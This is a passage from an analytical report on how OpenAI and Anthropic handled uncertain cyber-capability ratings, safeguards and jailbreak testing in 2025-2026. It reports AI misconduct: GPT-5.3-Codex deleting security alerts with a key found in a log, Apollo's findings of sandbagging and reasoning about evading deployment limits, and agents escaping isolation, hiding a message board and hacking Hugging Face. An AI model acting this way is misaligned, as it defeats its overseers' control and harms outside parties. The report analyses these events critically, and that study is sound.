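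They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. The possibility that Claude could enable an amateur to build a weapon was too plausible to dismiss, although the evidence did not show that it could. Poor evaluations are a much weaker objection to a company that adds safeguards because it does not know whether its model is safe than to one that claims its model is safe without them. Anthropic had at least tried to measure the model's effect on people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

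It is unclear why OpenAI did not take the precaution sooner. The LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes that o3, released in April, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI never explained why this did not amount to meaningful help for novices. OpenAI held that o3 remained below High. But if its earlier models were on the cusp, as it wrote in July, it is hard to see how OpenAI had ruled out the capability in April. A company that decides when to take precautions can delay them until its safeguards are ready, and the public cannot easily tell whether the evidence or the release schedule determined the date.

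The same post expresses doubt that OpenAI could keep skilled users from jailbreaking the model repeatedly, or that bans would work against someone with several accounts. It also describes OpenAI's single paragraph on the security of the weights as too vague to establish whether the company met its own High standard. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release. It considered the remaining risk small enough because such attacks would be hard to find, people who tried to get dangerous material risked a ban, and it expected to fix publicly known weaknesses quickly. *Risky Business*, a paper from the biosecurity organization NTI, is more favourable and presents OpenAI's use of the High classification without definitive evidence as an example for other developers to follow.

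Anthropic's current policy no longer prescribes a fixed level of protection when tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability. For a model like Opus 4, the company would instead have to argue in a Risk Report that the model's safeguards were adequate.

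## GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026: a cyber rating given as a precaution

In December 2025, OpenAI began preparing for the same kind of doubt about cyberattacks that it had already faced over biological weapons. It wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach" High cyber capability. Scores on its capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, in November. Part of the rise may have come from training the newer model to condense its earlier work as it went, so that it could continue a task over millions of tokens.

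OpenAI rated both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High in cybersecurity. The first model it treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High but could not rule it out, which is almost the same reason it had given for ChatGPT agent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded more certain. He wrote on X that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026).

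### Three tests that could exclude High but not confirm it

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid discovery. It chose one test for each skill and set a threshold on each test. If a model missed any threshold, it lacked a skill needed for High capability, so OpenAI could rule High out. OpenAI called strong results "necessary but not sufficient" because a model that passed all three tests might still fail against a real, well-defended target.

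| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture the flag | Finding and exploiting flaws | Level with its successor | Level with its predecessor | Whole campaigns against messy real systems |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | 87% | 90% | Flaws outside web applications |
| Cyber Range | Complete operations | 53% | 80% | Most defences of a hardened target |

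CVE-Bench is a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had technical trouble with the rest. OpenAI did not tell the model what the flaw was or show it the application's code. The model attempted each challenge three times, and OpenAI measured how often a single attempt succeeded, since an attacker who needs many attempts is more likely to set off an alarm.

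The Cyber Range consists of 15 simulated networks. OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each and counted one success as a pass, so the score reflects the model's best performance. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. The older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed nine, so a difference of one means little, but a gain of four is harder to attribute to chance.

Some individual successes were more informative than the total. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had done this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex found a flaw by probing the network, although OpenAI had expected models to look it up online.

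In one of the three failures, an exercise on evading detection, the model set off so many alerts that the exercise blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI closed this unintended loophole, and the model's later attempts at similar tricks failed. The scenario therefore counts as a failure, even though a real intruder might well do the same thing on a network with the same flaw.

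OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, but the text of the system card does not give the required scores. OpenAI wrote only that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the necessary consistency. If that judgement rested on CVE-Bench, the threshold lay between GPT-5.2-Codex's 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex's 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the gap is about three runs in 102, which could easily be chance. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how close either model was to them.

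The outside tests were inconclusive. Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra, gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, against 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but was slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.2-thinking, an older general-purpose model, matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of Irregular's categories, though Irregular ran the two models with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints.

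Specialists at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) obtained more worrying results when they used the model to find previously unknown bugs in real software. The model was still producing new findings after more than 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. Finding such bugs is close to one of the two abilities that define High. But specialists took part in the work, and OpenAI did not report how serious the bugs were or whether the model could exploit them unaided. OpenAI therefore had good reason neither to confirm that the model had reached High nor to rule it out.

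### A release with monitoring and identity checks

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards against misuse sufficient, and the company released the model to paying ChatGPT users immediately. According to The Decoder, it was available in the Codex app, on the command line, in code editors and on the web. OpenAI delayed access through its API, which lets other software send requests to the model automatically. Goldman linked this delay to the risk of automated use at scale. OpenAI had already delayed API access to GPT-5.2-Codex, which it had rated below High.

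OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as writing malware or stealing passwords, while still helping with ordinary security work. As with ChatGPT agent, a classifier and a second model monitored conversations, this time for harmful or high-risk cybersecurity material. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's developer guide, explains that the system rerouted suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. Staff could also restrict or ban accounts.

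On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model flagged 88.8% of the answers it should have, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged belonged in the harmful or high-risk categories. False alarms on this scale inconvenience legitimate users and, as OpenAI acknowledged, can make real attackers harder to find among the harmless cases.

That is one reason OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from its owner or an attacker, so the wording alone often reveals little. Logged-in users could do some high-risk work by default, under monitoring, but frequent high-risk work required them to verify their identity to keep the model's advanced abilities. Companies could apply for a whole team, and security researchers could ask to join an invitation-only programme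 with more permissive models. Members still could not use the models for unauthorized attacks. OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

By April, OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and had made them a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

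OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with known weaknesses in its safeguards. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the second monitoring model and found six that worked on every example. Another 2,151 hours of testing revealed 132 cases of harmful or high-risk material that the monitor should have blocked. The UK's AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours, and it succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests when AISI allowed up to 200 tries.

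OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the jailbreaks its testers found. It planned to fix them and expected its other safeguards to catch people who got past one layer. It also argued that severe harm comes from sustained campaigns rather than single actions, and that such campaigns give monitors more chances to notice an attacker. This describes many large attacks reasonably well, though an attacker may need the model for only one exploit.

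### The complaint under California law

Within five days of the release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its *Preparedness Framework*. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had also broken state law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who was "confident in our compliance".

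The complaint is about safeguards against a misaligned model, not against malicious users. A table in the *Preparedness Framework* lists the risks of High cyber capability and the safeguards required for them. The safeguards column requires High-standard protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no further condition. The risk column describes a model that could get around OpenAI's monitoring and other controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to realize a threat such as a cyberattack.

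OpenAI replied that the requirement in the safeguards column applies only when the condition in the risk column is met. In the system card, it called the existing wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and the spokesperson told Nolan that indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported this.

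OpenAI's reading has some logic, since the safeguards are meant to prevent the risk in the neighbouring column, and a model that soon needs human direction could hardly evade the company's controls for long. But the framework's appendix lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its protections against misalignment are sufficient, with tests of long-range autonomy as possible evidence. On that reading, a model's lack of autonomy could help OpenAI meet the requirement but would not exempt the company from it.

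OpenAI would have had trouble meeting the requirement. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but not in real time, and said this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also examined it and agreed with him. Gallagher relies on the Midas Project's own tracking, so her article is not independent support for the complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is better evidence of how an outsider reads the text, because it described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against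 misalignment before the dispute began.

The critics' reading fits the text better. Even if OpenAI had always intended the narrower rule, it noticed the problem before the release and could have amended the framework first, as the Midas Project pointed out. An earlier amendment would have let outsiders object before the company relied on the exception, though it would not have made the model safer.

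It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and the state does not appear to have announced any finding since. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and notes that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a release. The complaint also treated the *Preparedness Framework* as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, but it was made before OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

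### Whether a precautionary rating brings every duty with it

OpenAI handled doubt inconsistently. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability when it could not establish whether it did, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy when it could not reliably measure it. OpenAI never claimed that a precautionary rating carries fewer duties than a confirmed one. It wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with High, and its exception for models without long-range autonomy would apply equally to a model confirmed to have reached High.

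OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate complete cyber operations at the High level. A model that could do that would probably have long-range autonomy too, because OpenAI's definition of autonomy uses a cyberattack without human direction as its example. OpenAI could reply that its definition also covers deceiving people when an attack requires it, and that the model's failure on CyScenarioBench suggests it could not sustain a complicated operation. Both points are evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but they do not rule it out.

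The company also had no evidence that the model was inclined to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems or sabotage research. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but nonzero rates of covert behaviour. It also found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities and sometimes reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Such underperformance is especially concerning for a developer that relies on a model's inability to act alone.

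If a company can choose which safeguards to apply under a precautionary rating, it may leave out the ones it has not finished, which may be the ones it needs. Applying every duty removes that choice, but it also discourages the company from admitting doubt, particularly when a state can impose fines. The company might then claim on weak evidence to have ruled out High. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

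The *Preparedness Framework* has no rule for precautionary ratings. A regulator trying to enforce a duty that OpenAI had skipped might therefore have to show that the model really was High, which neither OpenAI nor its outside testers had managed to do.

People argued about autonomy again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, so it does not prove that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex in February. But the models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which would make it very hard for OpenAI to use the same exception for them.

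## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 in 2026: limited access before a wider release

On April 7, 2026, two months after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, mainly because of its cyber abilities. Only selected organizations received it, for defensive work. OpenAI had been unable to establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, but Anthropic had much less doubt about Mythos Preview because it had seen the model find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic did not yet have a way to offer the model to the public without also helping attackers. Nine weeks later, it decided it had found a way and released Claude Fable 5.

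### Who could use Mythos Preview, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a partner programme of the same name. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

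The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, such as searching their own and open-source software for flaws or testing their systems with simulated attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

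In the system card, Anthropic describes automated monitors that looked for three kinds of use: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms; developing exploits, which is sometimes legitimate but could do great harm; and searching for flaws, which is usually legitimate. The monitors could raise an alarm, but they did not block any of these uses, so that defenders could use the model freely. Anthropic planned to block the first kind, and most of the second, in any model it released generally. Until then, its protection against misuse depended heavily on choosing trustworthy partners.

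Anthropic chose this restriction voluntarily. The system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy has no cyber threshold, and Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in the areas the policy covers, though it was less sure about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

Some readers saw this as a failure of the policy, which would have let Anthropic sell the model to anyone. Others thought it showed only that the model posed a specific danger the policy was not written to cover. Anthropic acted more cautiously than its rules required, but outsiders had no published standard for judging when it could end the restriction.

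For the first time, Anthropic gave an early version of a model, Mythos Preview, a 24-hour review for misaligned behaviour before letting staff use it widely, because it feared the model could damage the company's systems. Staff began using the model on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but warned that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so skilled.

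By April 7, many partners had been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a significantly more capable model, and the system card contains one. Whether Anthropic published the discussion on time depends on whether giving a model to a few companies counts as releasing it.

### What Anthropic had seen the model do

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and browser. The model worked almost entirely without human steering. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the model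 combined several flaws to turn ordinary user access into full control of the machine.

The software's maintainers fixed all of these before Anthropic described them. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of the details. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can check them against the hash and confirm that Anthropic already had them in April. Until then, outsiders had to take the total largely on trust.

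Anthropic tested how well the model could build exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. For the new test, Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes in Firefox 147 and five attempts per group. Each model had to gain enough control of the browser's JavaScript engine to read a secret and copy it to another folder.

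Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, so the 250 attempts were not independent evidence of skill. When Anthropic removed those flaws and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, so a success was not a complete attack on the browser.

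The ordinary benchmarks added little information. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, on every attempt. On CyberGym, which measures how many of 1,507 known flaws a model can reproduce from short descriptions, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

The capabilities Anthropic described resemble the first of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical, but the published examples do not show that Mythos Preview met every part of that condition. If OpenAI had obtained the same results, it would at least have had trouble ruling out Critical.

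### The 32-step attack and the comparison with GPT-5.5

The best-known independent evidence came from The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through an average of 22 steps, compared with an average of 16 for Opus 4.6.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three successes to six could be luck. But the newer version also succeeded on Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial network, which makes a real improvement more likely.

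Between these two tests, AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release. The blog post *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (ypyl, 2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 also took a little over ten minutes to finish a reverse-engineering challenge that took human experts hours. Like the first version of Mythos Preview, it did not complete the industrial network.

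The blogger's summary ranks GPT-5.5 above Mythos Preview on the expert tasks, although AISI had scored Mythos Preview at 73% two weeks earlier. That gap is too small to matter, as is the difference of one success in ten on The Last Ones. Willison (2026) observed on April 30 that AISI had found the two models comparable, but that anyone could use GPT-5.5.

The two companies could decide differently on such similar results partly because their rules differ. OpenAI could release a model rated High if it had sufficient safeguards, and it had not yet rated any model Critical. Anthropic had no cyber rule to apply.

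OpenAI's safeguards were also further along. It had been monitoring cyber requests and checking the identity of some users since February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic's strongest public model in April, Opus 4.6, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. Anthropic wanted to test new safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model, which would be less dangerous if they failed, before relying on them for a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

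The companies may also have been looking at different abilities. AISI's network has no active defenders, and its weaknesses resemble those of a badly maintained company. Anthropic based its decision on the zero-days that Mythos Preview had found in real, well-maintained software. Two models that are equally good at moving through a weak network can still differ in how well they find flaws that experts have missed for decades. AISI's results therefore don't prove that Anthropic was too cautious or that OpenAI was careless.

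### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, they argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe.

The second half of this argument is weak. OpenAI released its model with safeguards, so the outcome does not show what would have happened if either company had released a model without safeguards. Attackers also have good reason to hide their use of a zero-day and may need time to turn new flaws into a large operation.

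The comparison supports a better objection, that if GPT-5.5 could help attackers nearly as much, Anthropic's restriction protected the public much less once GPT-5.5 was available. Anthropic had expected something like this. It wrote in April that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and presented the programme as a way to use them for defence first. On the public tests, the lead lasted little more than three weeks after the announcement, though the partners had started earlier.

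In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi defended the restriction, arguing that Mythos Preview posed a more definite danger than GPT-2 had because it could give attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" for essentially all software. Anthropic's evidence was narrower, covering every major operating system and browser and a range of other important programs.

### What the partners found

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on June 2, 2026, reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity through their own searches. That is an average of about 200 per partner.

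The figure shows that the model was useful outside Anthropic's laboratory and that partners used it on a large scale. It is a poor measure of how much safer their software became, because it counts the flaws partners found, whether or not they fixed them. An attacker who independently finds an unfixed flaw can still exploit it. Anthropic seems to have expected repair to be a bottleneck. When it launched the programme, it planned to issue advice on subjects including automated patching and ways to sort through far more reports.

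It is also hard to tell how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners would have found without Mythos Preview. The partners include some of the world's largest software and security companies, which search for flaws anyway and could use other AI models. A count of flaws found before the programme, or by similar companies outside it, would have made the model's contribution clearer.

Anthropic considered the results good enough to add about 150 organizations, bringing the programme to roughly 200 members. It still excluded most of the companies, hospitals and local governments that use the software. They would benefit only indirectly, by installing their suppliers' updates.

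### One model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the organizations that already had Mythos Preview. They are the same underlying model, and differ in what the safeguards allow:

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at launch | About 50 organizations | The public | Existing users of Mythos Preview |
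| Risky cyber requests | Monitored but answered | Passed to a weaker model | Answered, with cyber safeguards lifted |
| Price per million input and output tokens | $25 and $125 | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50 |

The new model was at least as dangerous as the one Anthropic had withheld. In its launch post, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. But Anthropic had become more confident in its safeguards, which it now called "robust enough for a general release". In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

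The main safeguard is a set of classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). When a request triggers a classifier, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A user whose harmless question triggers a classifier still gets a useful answer instead of a refusal.

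In one of Anthropic's tests of the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks with the classifiers on, though nobody tried to get round them. Outside researchers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one. Another tester found that Fable 5 refused every harmful request about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences, even when the tester used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

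However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing. The safeguards still seem stronger than those on GPT-5.3-Codex, for which AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours, but the two tests were not identical. A thousand hours is also far less time than attackers around the world can spend on a public model.

Anthropic wanted jailbreaks to take so much time and effort to find that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale, but it did not claim that the classifiers were unbeatable. To help with detection, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that its staff could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

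The safeguards also inconvenienced ordinary users. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. It estimated that the switch to Opus 4.8 happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but people who work in security or biology would encounter it far more often. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. Anthropic replied that it had chosen strict safeguards to release the model sooner and intended to narrow them later.

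### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

The release lasted three days. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. The Commerce Department used national security export controls to impose the order, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

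Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

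In the following weeks, Anthropic tested how much capability the Amazon technique had exposed. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic explained the bypass by what it calls a safety margin. Fable 5's classifiers block dangerous requests, ambiguous ones and many that are almost certainly harmless. For example, they may block a request to find mistakes in a piece of code, even though weaker models do this every day. Someone who tricks the classifiers into allowing that request has found a jailbreak, but gains only what other models already offer. A universal jailbreak would be far more serious, because it would give access to all the attack skills that Anthropic meant to reserve for Mythos 5.

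If Anthropic's tests were sound, they are good evidence that the Amazon technique itself did not make attackers more dangerous, but weaker evidence against the worry that somebody could extend it. Officials were dealing with a three-day-old model. They had evidence that its safeguards could fail but no agreed way to measure how badly. Asking for a short pause would have been easier to defend than an immediate order based on nationality, which treated a hospital's security team abroad the same as a hostile state.

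Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. By Anthropic's account, researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

On June 26, the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials cared most about knowing who the users were. Until then, organizations that had used Mythos 5 for defense could not use it, though the order did not cover the older Mythos Preview.

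American law did not require anyone to approve Fable 5 before its release, but the government could still force it off the market within hours. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials also asked Anthropic's rival OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### New rules for jailbreaks and for access

After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

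- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

On the first criterion, the Amazon technique would score very low if Anthropic's comparisons are right. Such a scale could help officials avoid treating every jailbreak as an emergency. But the companies drafting it also sell the models. And because the scale compares each jailbreak with existing tools, new jailbreaks will look less serious as those tools improve.

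Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It offered staff and computing power for the tests. These promises are voluntary, and Anthropic asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all leading developers.

Anthropic has kept separate public and restricted versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later model that only vetted organizations can use, while the public gets the same underlying model with safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2. Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and Anthropic has moved the original Glasswing partners to a level called Specialized Access.

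## Astra in August 2026: slowing work because Critical could not be ruled out

OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026 for two reasons. In July, several of its models broke into another company's systems during a test. In August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in. OpenAI often gave both reasons together when it announced pauses and new security rules, although each reason led to different measures.

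### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. Some of the agents, copies of a model that each work on their own task, bypassed their isolation and left messages for one another on an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July and restarted its cyber evaluations, but the agents soon restored their message board and regained access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they then broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to ExploitGym, a cyber benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. One unreleased model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents also used exposed login details for four accounts at other services. METR, an independent group, counted roughly 700 agents that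 attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 that exchanged messages, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to examine only July 7 to 13, so their analysis does not cover the earlier escapes. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on July 20, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

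### The statement of August 7

OpenAI was already slowing its research before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It cited Astra's strong performance in preliminary evaluations, together with expert assessments. It published no scores and did not name the tests. The only comparison it gave was that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models as High rather than Critical.

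OpenAI also did not say who the experts were or whether they worked for the company. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) nevertheless called them outside experts, which would make their judgement more independent.

It is also unclear who at OpenAI made the decision. Later in August, the Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed models for severe risks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

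OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, but some journalists reported that it had. The headline of ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* said that Astra had "passed" a critical threshold, and the article stated that OpenAI had rated the model Critical, although it also described this as a suspicion. After OpenAI briefed reporters on August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* correctly reported that Astra "may have reached" the threshold, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote that OpenAI had determined that the model presented a Critical risk. The difference mattered because OpenAI's policy calls for a halt to development once a model reaches Critical.

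A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. Altman wrote on X that the company needed a little longer to release Astra safely, but that he still intended to make it generally available. He did not think keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was a good strategy (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). Unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI planned from the start to offer the model to the public.

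### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

OpenAI described its pauses on August 18 and added details on September 1. Several of them concern reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI paused | Whose work it affected | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet through tools | Researchers using any frontier model | From July, until OpenAI had checked each type of work | The break-in |
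| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Teams training those models, including Astra | Two weeks | Mainly the break-in |
| Activities with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | Staff who trained, tested or used Astra | From August 7, with many still on hold on August 18 | The finding about Astra |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Apparently the team training future versions of Astra | Until August 28 | Both |
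| Some smaller experimental training runs | Researchers | Still on hold on September 1 | Not stated separately |

OpenAI did not give dates for the two-week pause, but it described the pause in the past tense on August 18, so the pause had probably begun by August 4, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. This fits OpenAI's September 1 explanation that it had paused the training after the break-in to make its systems more secure. At the August briefing, however, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. The safeguards may well have had several causes, but OpenAI listed the delayed training runs among its responses to the break-in.

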